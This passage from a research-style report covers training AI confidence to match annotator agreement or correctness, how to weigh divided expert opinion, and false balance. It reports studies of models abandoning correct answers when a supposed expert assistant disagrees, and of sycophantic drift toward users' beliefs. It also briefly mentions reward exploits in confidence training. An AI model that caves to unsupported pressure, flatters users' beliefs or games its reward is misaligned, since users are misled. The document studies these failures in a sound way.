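The training carried over only partly to other tasks. After training on emotion, the model's gap on sarcasm was 0.301, smaller than the untrained model's 0.423 but twice that of the model trained on sarcasm. It matched the majority on only 56% of the sarcasm examples.

Agreement among readers is a sensible target for a confidence score about offensiveness. Someone deciding whether to post a joke wants to know how people will take it, so "about 60% of readers would find this offensive" is a useful answer. Agreement fits sarcasm slightly less well, because readers can be wrong about whether the writer meant a remark sarcastically.

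For either task, the answer also depends on who the readers are. In a dataset on irony, Bisharat and colleagues found that the majority answer among men differed from the majority answer among women on 26% of the texts. Training a model on the share of all annotators who chose each answer improved its fit to both groups but did not narrow the gap between them, because the model still gave one distribution for everyone.

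The same reward would penalize confidence in the correct answer to a factual question that most annotators get wrong. If four of five annotators say that Los Angeles is west of Reno, a model earns the full reward for saying "west" with 0.8 confidence, but only 0.21 for correctly saying "east" with 0.99 confidence. DPUA's developers limit it to subjective tasks, which they contrast with mathematics and factual questions. A developer who used the reward to train a general-purpose assistant would first need a reliable way to separate the two kinds of question.

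### Predicting which texts divide people

A model can match people's answers well on average without identifying the texts that divide them. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore measures both the distance between the model's probabilities and the share of annotators who chose each label, and the correlation across texts between the model's uncertainty and the annotators'. A model that gave 75–25 on every text might have a moderate distance, but its uncertainty would never vary, so it would not indicate which texts are disputed.

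In April 2026, Inoshita and colleagues found such a difference when they compared emotion labels from four language models with those from human annotators. All four models' uncertainty tracked the annotators' uncertainty only weakly. The researchers measured each model's distance from the annotators by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Qwen3-8B was the closest, at 0.45, and the others were between 0.56 and 0.59. But its uncertainty tracked the annotators' hardly better than the other models' did. The researchers attribute its low distance to cautious answers, since it chose "neutral" much more often than people did.

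RoBERTa, the model trained on annotators' labels, tracked the annotators' uncertainty about twice as well, with a distance of 0.30. It did much better even on comments where all the annotators agreed, with a distance of 0.10 compared with 0.31 to 0.56 for the language models.

The language models did best when a comment named the emotion. The correlation between a model's answers and the annotators' was above 0.6 for gratitude, which people often express with a word like "thanks", but at most 0.15 for approval, which readers usually have to infer.

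Making a model's answers more random brought their distribution closer to people's, but did not always make the model better at identifying disputed comments. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's randomness setting from 0 to 1 reduced the distance between the two distributions from 0.575 to 0.554, while the model's correlation stayed at about 0.21. A correction fitted separately to each emotion reduced the distance by 12% to 14% for three of the models but increased it for Qwen3-8B.

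The study probably understates how well the models tracked disagreement. Each comment had only three to five annotators, so the measured disagreement was imprecise, which lowers any correlation with it. The models were also small.

Bisharat and colleagues found the same problem in models trained for the task. Their adjustments brought the probabilities closer to the annotators' shares overall, but the spread of those probabilities detected disputed comments with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than chance. Yadav also found in the earlier moderation audit that a classifier's confidence poorly predicted which comments divided raters.

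### Training confidence to match correctness

For questions with a known answer, developers can reward a model for being right, most simply by giving it 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this reward is not a proper scoring rule and should produce an overconfident model. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and an admission of doubt earns nothing.

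Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, because the Brier score is proper. The average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p*². An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average and one that is 40% likely earns 0.16, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer.

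Replacing the Brier score with log loss would break this second property. A model that reports 60% confidence in an answer that is 60% likely to be right would earn, on average, 0.6 minus a penalty of 0.673, or −0.073. It could instead earn exactly 0 by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that suitably bounded scoring rules avoid this problem. The exploit may be rare in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports experiments with rewards that allowed such exploits, which showed no concrete evidence that models used them.

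The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. After training with the simple right-or-wrong reward, the model answered 63% of the test questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. With the combined reward, its accuracy was 62% and its ECE was 0.03.

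On six other sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the simple reward, and 0.21 after training with the combined one. The model's ability to judge its own answers therefore carried over to new kinds of questions, but with much larger errors.

Several later methods also use the Brier score. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies it directly to the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence scores, so it needs no reinforcement learning. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from users who differ in how much risk of error they will accept. Averaging the rewards suited to each user gives 2*q* × *correct* − *q*², which is algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues' formula. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, before its final answer.

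The two approaches reward opposite replies to the question about Los Angeles and Reno if four of five annotators say "west":

| Reply | Reward for matching annotators | Reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| West, 80% sure | 1.00 | −0.64 |
| West, 99% sure | 0.81 | −0.98 |
| East, 60% sure | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| East, 99% sure | 0.21 | 1.00 |

An answer counts as correct if it matches an answer key, which people write. Damani and colleagues checked whether the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer in the dataset. If the people who write a key share a popular false belief, training on the key will make the model confident in that belief. If the key consists of majority labels, as it would for sarcasm, the model will learn the probability that an answer is the majority label. Training on correctness therefore needs answers that someone has checked against evidence other than opinion,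 such as a map or a biopsy.

### Training two separate outputs

A model could avoid the conflict by giving two numbers: the share of a named group that holds a view and the probability that the view is true. Developers would train and score the first on answers from members of the group and the second on verified facts. By the derivation above, each number would have its own best value.

Suppose 80% of people say that Los Angeles is west of Reno, which is false. A model should report 0.80 as the share of people who agree and a number near zero as its own confidence that the claim is true. If it used 0.80 for both, it would match the share exactly but have a Brier score of 0.64 on the claim. If it used 0.01 for both, it would be right about the claim but understate the share by 79 percentage points.

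Baan and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar division for classifiers. They argue that the probabilities over labels should represent people's answers, and that something else, such as a second component trained to predict errors, should estimate whether the model is wrong. They also point out that ordinary training does not reward a classifier for representing uncertainty about its own correctness.

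Researchers who use the "surprisingly popular" method already ask people both for their own answer and for the share of other respondents they expect to agree with them. Suppose 80% answer "west", but respondents expect on average that 90% will. The method selects "east", because 20% chose it and only 10% were expected to. This works when the people who know the right answer also know that it is unpopular. A model that gives only one number cannot report both that it is confident in an answer and that it expects few people to agree.

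Several experiments support parts of the proposal. DPUA shows that developers can train a model's stated confidence to follow agreement, and the work on correctness rewards shows that they can train it to follow accuracy. Bisharat and colleagues found that the two are useful for different purposes. When they sent human moderators the 30% of comments the model was least certain about, the model matched the majority label on 77.0% of the rest. Adding perfect knowledge of how far annotators disagreed raised this only to 77.2%. They recommend choosing comments for review by the model's confidence and showing moderators the predicted distribution separately, but nobody tested whether the distribution helps moderators make better decisions.

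A model may also be unsure of the share itself. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, measure this by training a model on pairs of answers. Suppose a model can't distinguish comments that offend 90% of readers from comments that offend 10%, and meets both equally often. It predicts a 50% chance that a reader will be offended by any of them. If it learns that one reader was offended by a comment, it should raise its prediction for the next reader to 82%, because the comment is probably one that offends 90% of readers.

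The size of the change shows how much the model doesn't know. Multiplying the original probability by the increase gives 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, the variance of the true share around the model's prediction. Its square root, 0.4, is the distance from 50% to either 90% or 10%. Johnson and colleagues prove that this works for any model that is calibrated on pairs, and the method performed well on ambiguous images and in artificial language tasks.

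Like Lail's method for choosing which items to label, this measures how uncertain the model is about the distribution of people's answers, not about the facts. If the model confidently predicts that 80% of people say "west", one more person saying so will not change its prediction, even though the answer is false. None of these experiments trains a model to predict both the share of people who give an answer and the probability that the answer is true for the same questions, so they do not show how well the two would work together.

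Testing that would require questions that have both independent opinions from a named group and a separately verified answer. Examples include trivia questions put to a representative sample of adults, or photographs of moles with dermatologists' votes and later biopsies. One opinion per question can be enough for training, but measuring the model's ignorance of the share takes at least two. Checking the share on an individual question takes many more. If opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the share is about 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with 100.

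The dataset should also contain many questions that most people get wrong. If the majority were right on 95% of the questions, a model could score well by basing its probability of truth on the predicted share, but it would fail on the popular misconceptions that the second number is meant to help identify. Researchers would also need to check whether training one output makes the other worse. In the experiment by Groot and colleagues, training on people's varied answers made one of two models worse at questions with a single right answer.

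For questions whose answers nobody can yet verify, such as which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, developers could train and score only the predicted share. Damani and colleagues' results on unfamiliar kinds of questions suggest that the probability of truth would be less well calibrated on these questions.

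## What a split among experts says about the truth

If seven of ten experts accept a claim, that is evidence for it, but the claim doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being true. The right probability could be close to 100% or well below 50%, depending on how often these experts are right, whether they formed their opinions independently, and how plausible the claim was to begin with.

### Seven for, three against

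Suppose ten experts judge a claim that starts out as likely to be true as false. Each is right 60% of the time, and one expert's mistakes don't make another's more likely. A "yes" vote then has a 60% chance if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, so it multiplies the odds in the claim's favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, while a "no" vote divides them by 1.5. Seven "yes" votes and three "no" votes bring the odds to 1.5⁷/1.5³ = 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. If each expert is right 70% of the time, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 2.33, and the same split gives a probability of 97%.

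On these assumptions, only the majority's lead matters, which here is four votes. A vote of 52 to 48 among 100 experts would also give 84%. A vote of 14 to 6 among 20 experts would give 96%, although the majority's share is still 70%.

The result changes a great deal if any of the assumptions is wrong:

| Assumptions | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Even prior odds, independent experts, each right 60% of the time | 84% |
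| The same, but each expert is right 70% of the time | 97% |
| The same as the first row, but the experts are only guessing | 50% |
| The same as the first row, but the claim had a 10% chance beforehand | 36% |
| The same as the first row, but the experts accept 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones | 48% |
| The same as the first row, but the seven all repeat one source and count as one | 31% |

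If half of the claims are true, experts who accept 80% of true claims and 60% of false ones are right 60% of the time. But ten such experts would cast, on average, eight "yes" votes for a true claim and six for a false one, so seven "yes" votes hardly favour either possibility. Dermatologists who call a mole malignant whenever they are in doubt could produce this pattern.

If the seven all repeat one source, they amount to one vote against three, and the odds fall to 1/1.5², or 1 to 2.25. Higher accuracy lowers the odds further. At 70% accuracy, the probability that the claim is true is 16%. The seven would have to be worth three independent votes to bring the probability back to 50%.

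Often nobody knows how accurate the experts are. Suppose they are equally likely to be guessing or to be right 70% of the time. If they are guessing, a seven-to-three vote in favour has an 11.7% chance whether or not the claim is true. If they are 70% accurate, it has a 26.7% chance when the claim is true and a 0.9% chance when it is false. A claim that had a 50% probability before the vote therefore has a probability of (11.7 + 26.7)/(11.7 + 26.7 + 11.7 + 0.9), or about 75%, after it. If the experts are instead as likely to be right 30% of the time as 70%, because the whole field may have adopted a bad theory, the vote doesn't help and the probability stays at 50%. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence from outside the vote, such as how the same experts did on earlier questions that have since been answered.

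### When experts are not independent

Taken literally, the calculation implies that a 700 to 300 vote among experts who are each right 60% of the time makes a claim practically certain. Few people would conclude this about a live scientific controversy, and rightly so, because experts in a field have often studied under the same teachers and read the same papers, and so tend to make the same mistakes.

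Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out what a second opinion adds. Suppose an expert accepts a claim and a colleague agrees. The colleague's agreement multiplies the odds by

chance that the colleague agrees when the expert is right / chance that the colleague agrees when the expert is wrong

A guru's follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the follower's opinion adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with an expert 80% of the time regardless of whether the expert is right. But if a colleague agrees 80% of the time when the expert is right and 40% of the time when the expert is wrong, the ratio is 2. With even prior odds and an expert who is right 60% of the time, the colleague's agreement raises the probability that the expert is right from 60% to 75%.

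Two experts can communicate and still be independent in this sense. Goldman points out that a colleague might listen to the expert's reasons, look for flaws and agree only after finding none. Scientists who criticise one another's work can therefore be partly independent even if they all work from the same papers.

Conversely, people's opinions can be dependent even if nobody deliberately copies anyone else. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. If students hold a view because their teacher does, their opinions add nothing to the teacher's. Kelly also credits Hartry Field with the point that two people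 who would react to the evidence in the same way count as one, even if neither has influenced the other. For example, several dermatologists might all be misled by the same feature of a photograph.

*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can be informative, for example, if they choose their leader carefully, because many of them choosing the same leader suggests that the leader has good judgement. Goldman's ratio can allow for this, because careful followers are more likely to agree with a leader who is right. But seven people who repeat one source should then count as exactly one vote only if their choice of source provides no information about its quality.

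### How an outsider can choose between experts

Someone who can't judge the technical arguments may still have reason to trust one expert more than another. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

An outsider can sometimes learn from a debate without following the details. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this suggests that the first knows more, though a practised speaker can give the same impression. Credentials largely show that established experts approve of someone, so they provide little independent evidence when a whole field shares a bias.

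Financial interests are often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An outsider who counted the studies without checking who paid for them could get a misleading picture of expert opinion.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. In 2000, most people had no way of knowing whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who makes many correct predictions of this kind demonstrates expertise to people who know no astronomy. Track records are less helpful when the answer never becomes obvious, as in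 many philosophical disputes.

Such evidence can outweigh a majority. Goldman argues that even if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, an outsider who knew something about how each group forms its beliefs would not be justified in siding with the creationists. He assumes that creationists rely more on their leaders' opinions.

### Giving an equal's opinion equal weight

The problem is different for someone who has studied the question and already has an opinion. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired than usual or has drunk more wine. Christensen argues that each should consider the two answers about equally likely.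 Philosophers call people in this position *epistemic peers*, meaning roughly that neither has any advantage in judging the question.

Christensen uses an example to challenge the idea that two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence without either having to change their mind. Two doctors agree on all the facts about a very sick patient. One gives theory A a probability of 65% and theory B 35%, because A is simpler. The other reverses the numbers, because B fits the data better. If A is right, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. The doctor who favours A can hardly say that B is just as well supported and still insist on that treatment. The doctor must either believe that the colleague has weighed the evidence badly or become less confident in A.

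Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the *equal weight view* with an argument about horse races. Suppose you and a friend judge many close finishes, you have no reason to think either of you is better at it, and nobody tells you the official results. If you could be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could be almost certain that you were the better judge, having learned only that the two of you disagreed. Elga considers this absurd, even if you really are the better judge.

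His rule also covers people who are not equals. When you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you might expect to be right in 80% of your disagreements on hot days, and should be 80% confident when one occurs. The rule also explains why you needn't take seriously a friend's claim that each person's share of a modest dinner is $280. Before doing the sum, you would have expected an answer that struck you as absurd to be wrong.

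Critics often object that the equal weight view would force people to give up nearly all their opinions on politics, morality and philosophy. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as equals on these subjects. Someone who thinks a friend is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants will also expect the friend to be wrong about abortion. This reply avoids that conclusion, but it means people will defer most to those who already share their views. Elga accepts this, though he says the view still requires much more deference than most people show. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, objects that because some philosophers reject the equal weight view, those who accept it seem obliged to become less confident in it.

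Kelly's objection is more serious, because it concerns what makes a belief reasonable. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of only 0.3 for a claim. Both misread it, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to split the difference and settle on 0.8. Yet neither has offered any good reason to believe the claim, and the evidence still counts against it.

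### Letting the evidence count as well

Kelly proposes the *total evidence view*, on which a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it. His example is a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and becomes almost certain it is true. A respected colleague studies the proof and declares it unsound. The mathematician should become somewhat less confident, because even careful people make mistakes they don't notice. But the proof is still very strong evidence, so the mathematician shouldn't give the colleague's opinion equal weight. If the entire mathematical community independently rejects the proof, the mathematician should become much less confident.

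On the total evidence view, as more peers judge the evidence independently, their opinions count for more and the original evidence for less. With enough peers, the view gives almost the same advice as the equal weight view. But the evidence can also make a peer's opinion nearly worthless, as when a friend splitting a bill calculates one person's share as more than the whole bill.

The main difficulty with the total evidence view is that people who have misread the evidence often feel as sure as those who have read it correctly. If both parties to a disagreement follow Kelly's advice, each may conclude that the evidence favours their own side. Elga's argument about the horse races applies to them too, since comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal who made the mistake. Kelly answers that good reasoning can justify a belief even when bad reasoning feels the same, and that people are not completely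 blind to the quality of their reasoning. He may be right about who is justified, but the two people still need some further check, such as a calculator or a record of past disagreements, to find out which of them it is.

On both views, it also matters whether people have the same evidence. Suppose the chance of rain starts at 50%, and two forecasters each put it at 80% from independent data. Each set of data supports odds of 4 to 1, so together they support 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the forecasters had used the same data, their agreement would mainly show that neither had misread it, and the probability should stay much closer to 80%.

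### Asking people what others will answer

The *surprisingly popular* method, which compares people's own answers with their predictions of everyone else's, can sometimes find the truth when the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy introduced it in *Nature* in 2017, using the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg.

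Suppose, using invented numbers, that 65% of people answer "yes" and predict on average that 80% of others will too. The other 35% know about Harrisburg but also know that many people don't, so they predict that 70% will answer "yes". The average prediction is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%. Only 65% actually answer "yes", so "no" gets 35% instead of the predicted 23.5%. The method therefore selects "no", the surprisingly popular answer.

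To see why this can work, suppose people have a realistic idea of how others respond to such questions. When a famous city is the capital, 90% say that it is, and when it isn't, 65% still say so. Nobody is completely sure which case applies to Philadelphia, so all the predictions fall between 65% and 90%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the true share is 65% and "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted. If it were the capital, the share would be 90% and "yes" would get more votes than predicted. In both cases, the correct answer is the one that gets more votes than people expected.

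Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. The paper with the earlier Los Angeles and Reno example tested the method on sports results and the 2018 US midterm elections. When used on people with demonstrated expertise, the method did slightly better than other ways of combining their predictions.

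The method would probably be less useful for a well-publicised split among experts. If everyone in a field has read a survey showing that 70% of their colleagues accept a theory, they will all predict 70% and neither side will be surprisingly popular.

### How models react to an expert who disagrees

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested what models do when a supposed expert contradicts them. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law. Each came with an excerpt from a document, such as a research abstract or a contract, that was meant to settle the answer.

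A model first answered each question from the excerpt. The researchers then used three separate prompts to ask it to reconsider, each starting from that same first answer. The first prompt only asked the model to think again. The second added that a different assistant had given the opposite answer. The third also described that assistant as specialised in the subject. The "expert" was another AI system, not a person, and it gave no reasons or new evidence.

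Accuracy fell in all five main models after the expert-labelled disagreement:

| Model | Correct at first | Change after expert-labelled disagreement | Difference from anonymous disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | −16.1 points | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | −11.0 points | −5.2 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | −6.8 points | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | −2.3 points | −3.8 points |
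| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | −1.9 points | −0.9 points |

The last column compares the model's accuracy after the two kinds of disagreement. The expert label clearly made GPT-4o-mini and Llama less accurate, but it made Gemini more accurate, and its effects on Claude and Mistral were too small to distinguish from zero. Contradicting Claude made it much less accurate with or without the expert label.

The models were somewhat selective in changing their answers. GPT-4o-mini reversed 28.2% of its wrong answers and 16.9% of its right ones when the expert disagreed. But it started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so it lost about 14.7 points of accuracy and gained only 3.7. To break even, a model that starts with 87% accuracy must be 6.7 times (87/13) as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. GPT-4o-mini was only 1.7 times as likely.

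Disagreement can still be a good reason to lower confidence. Suppose a model is 87% sure of an answer, and an independent source that is right 70% of the time contradicts it. The odds that the model is right fall from 6.7 to 1 to about 2.9 to 1, or 74%. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. It should reverse it only if the source is more than 87% accurate, but the prompts in the main test gave no information about the assistant's accuracy.

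Some of the lost accuracy may have come from randomness in how the models produced their answers. A model that still slightly favoured its first answer could write the opposite one. The researchers measured the preferences of the two open models and found that Llama still favoured its original answer in 63% of its reversals, and Mistral in 27%. In these cases the model had only become less confident, but its written answer changed, sometimes from wrong to right. Randomness can't explain every reversal, because in a smaller test with the randomness set to zero, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (a different model from the Gemini in the table) still reversed between 2.4% and 9.6% of their answers after expert-labelled disagreement.

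The five main models are old or small. Tang and Lin also tested four newer ones on 250 questions, with somewhat different prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points after expert-labelled disagreement, Grok 4.5 lost 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 2.7. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and gained 0.4 points, or one question.

To fix this, the researchers told models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. With this instruction, three of the main models abandoned 76 right answers instead of 171 and corrected 45 wrong answers instead of 39. The instruction was less effective when the expert gave a short argument. Claude Sonnet 4 then adopted a wrong answer 20.2% of the time instead of 24.7%, and none of the other models tested improved significantly. Even a wrong argument is harder for a model to dismiss than a bare opinion, because it gives the model something to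 evaluate.

### When a model can be more confident than the experts are divided

A model can sometimes be very confident from a divided vote alone. If it has good reason to think that ten experts are independent and each right 70% of the time, a seven-to-three vote justifies 97% confidence in the majority's answer.

A model can also be more confident than the vote suggests if it has decisive evidence that the experts lacked. If ten dermatologists split over a photograph and the model has the biopsy report, the split should hardly affect its answer. The mathematician in Kelly's example could be much more confident if a reliable proof-checking program had verified every step, because the colleagues' doubts would be less likely to reflect a real mistake. The model may also have evidence that many of the votes should count for little, for example because a large group is repeating one flawed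 study.

The split should lower a model's confidence when the experts judged the same evidence separately, have a good record, and show no identifiable fault. The model's impression that it has read the evidence correctly is then weak support for its answer, because it could have the same impression after misreading the evidence. A better guide is how often the model has been right in similar disagreements. For yes-or-no questions, suppose a model is right 95% of the time, a panel's majority is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model is right and the majority wrong on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of questions, while the reverse happens on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When they disagree, the model should be about 83% confident in its answer (19/23). If both are right 90% of the time, it should be only 50% confident, however sure it was beforehand.

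A language model learns much of what it knows about a field from papers the experts wrote, so when it agrees with the majority, it may be repeating their view rather than confirming it. If so, its agreement adds little evidence by Goldman's ratio. A model that is 90% confident in the majority's position shouldn't count its own opinion as an eleventh vote unless it has checked the reasoning in a way that could have exposed a mistake.

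A model has no decisive evidence about the interpretation of quantum mechanics that physicists lack, and it has no record of resolved disputes to rely on. It also can't treat the share of physicists who favour an interpretation as the probability that it is right, because most respondents to the *Nature* survey did not claim that their preferred interpretation was right. A model that has studied the same arguments may still favour one interpretation, but it has little reason to be nearly certain of it.

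## False balance on settled factual questions

Experts almost all agree on some questions that divide the public, such as whether humans evolved. A model that answers such a question with "people disagree", or gives each side a paragraph, creates false balance even if every sentence in its answer is true. Journalists made this mistake long before language models existed, and much of the research on it concerns newspapers and broadcasters.

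### Balanced reporting in the news

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 news stories and drew a random sample of 636. In this sample, 340 articles dealt with whether human activity contributes to warming:

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of articles |
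|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Presented only the case for a human contribution | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff cite Dunwoody and Peters, who argued that typical journalists have neither the time nor the expertise to judge a scientific claim, so they quote both sides instead. In 1995, for example, a Washington Post article on the causes and hazards of warming quoted a forecaster who expected the greenhouse theory to become the biggest scientific gaffe of the century.

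The researchers compared the coverage with a scientific consensus taken mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. By that standard, the newspapers gave significantly too much balance in every year from 1990. The geneticist Steve Jones writes in the BBC Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011) that there was a genuine scientific debate about climate change two decades earlier, so some of the earliest "balanced" articles may have described a real dispute accurately. Equal treatment is harder to defend in articles published after the IPCC reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate in the mid-1990s.

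The BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, had asked Jones to assess the broadcaster's science coverage. Jones thought the coverage was generally very good, and researchers at Imperial College London found no significant factual errors in the programmes they analysed. The main criticism was that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality rules too rigidly. Jones imagines a mathematician who discovers that 2 + 2 = 4, an activist who insists that it is 5, and a presenter who concludes that the sum is about 4.5 but that the debate goes on.

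A more serious example was the claim that the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) causes autism. Jones cites a survey from the height of the panic, when experts had already discredited the claim. Most respondents thought there must be equal evidence for both sides because the media had given both equal time.

A broadcaster can also make a fact look like an opinion by attributing it to someone. When the physicist Brian Cox called astrology rubbish on television, viewers complained, and the BBC replied that the comments reflected Cox's own belief. Jones objected that astrology is wrong because four centuries of evidence contradict it, not because a professor thinks so.

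Some editors defended including fringe views. Helen Boaden, the director of BBC News, had reported on HIV in Africa and thought it legitimate to mention that some local people blamed witchcraft. A report of what people believe can be true, and it can be useful because beliefs affect how an epidemic spreads. It becomes false balance only if the journalist also presents witchcraft as a possible cause of HIV.

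False balance persisted after it was recognised as a problem. According to Ponsford (2014), in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*, Jones told a public debate that the BBC was still making the same mistakes. A few months later, the BBC Trust's *Trust Conclusions on the Executive Report on Science Impartiality Review Actions* (2014) asked programme makers to establish where scientific agreement lies and make that clear to audiences.

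### What two-sided presentation does to readers

A natural remedy is to quote both sides and say how many experts support each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works. In three experiments, about 740 people saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed and negative reviews, then estimated its overall score on a review website. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew how Koehler had chosen them.

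The excerpts made people slightly worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect ranged from 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations and was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which forced them to pay attention to it.

Koehler then showed 393 people one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed:

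| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Raising the federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

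About half the participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Even though they had seen the exact percentages, these participants perceived less agreement among the economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the two statements that did divide the panel.

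Unlike those two sets of experiments, later work used a scientific controversy. Imundo and Rapp (2021) found in three experiments that reading a climate contrarian's views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when they also read the consensus view. This happened whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Northwestern University (2022) reports that reminding participants of the broader consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers, though Koehler's results suggest that such reminders may not remove the whole effect.

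### How a model could make the same mistake

A model could create false balance by treating public opinion as expert opinion, because next-word training rewards it for reproducing what people write about a controversy, whether or not they are experts. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, suggest that models usually give mainstream answers to technical questions because mainstream science dominates online text about them. It should dominate less on vaccines or evolution, which many non-experts write about. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, says developers should test for failures such as suggesting "mixed opinions" about vaccines and autism. This shows only that developers expect the problem. The mechanism is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it causes false balance.

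Labels can also present a settled fact as a dispute. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) divides ten test topics into historical, opinion-based and factual ones, and classes the main cause of climate change as opinion-based, along with abortion and freedom of speech. The paper only tests models, but a developer who sorted training examples this way and rewarded balanced answers on "opinion" topics would teach a model false balance about climate change. Training a model's confidence to match annotators' agreement, as DPUA does, carries a similar risk, though DPUA's developers did not test it on factual questions.

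There is better evidence that training can make models sound neutral. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a model trained to follow instructions gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 political prompts in a test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,240 pairs of political prompts that aimed to make a model more even-handed. Even-handedness is a reasonable goal for questions of value, but a reward for neutrality applies equally to settled facts unless developers build in the distinction. Neither experiment shows that neutrality on political questions carries over to scientific ones.

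The amount of hedging also may not reflect the evidence. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models on 14 political topics and found that every model hedged the "con" side more than the "pro" side. The average difference was 0.43 on a five-point scale, and the pattern held in all 16 languages tested.

Finally, a model could yield to a user who doubts the facts. Training on human preferences can make models *sycophantic*, meaning they shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe. Tang and Lin's experiments showed that models often abandon right answers when another assistant contradicts them. A sycophantic model might also weaken a correct answer without reversing it, moving from "vaccines do not cause autism" to "there are arguments on both sides". Researchers have tested for this directly on settled science and mostly found that models do not do it.

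### Sceptical users and three small models

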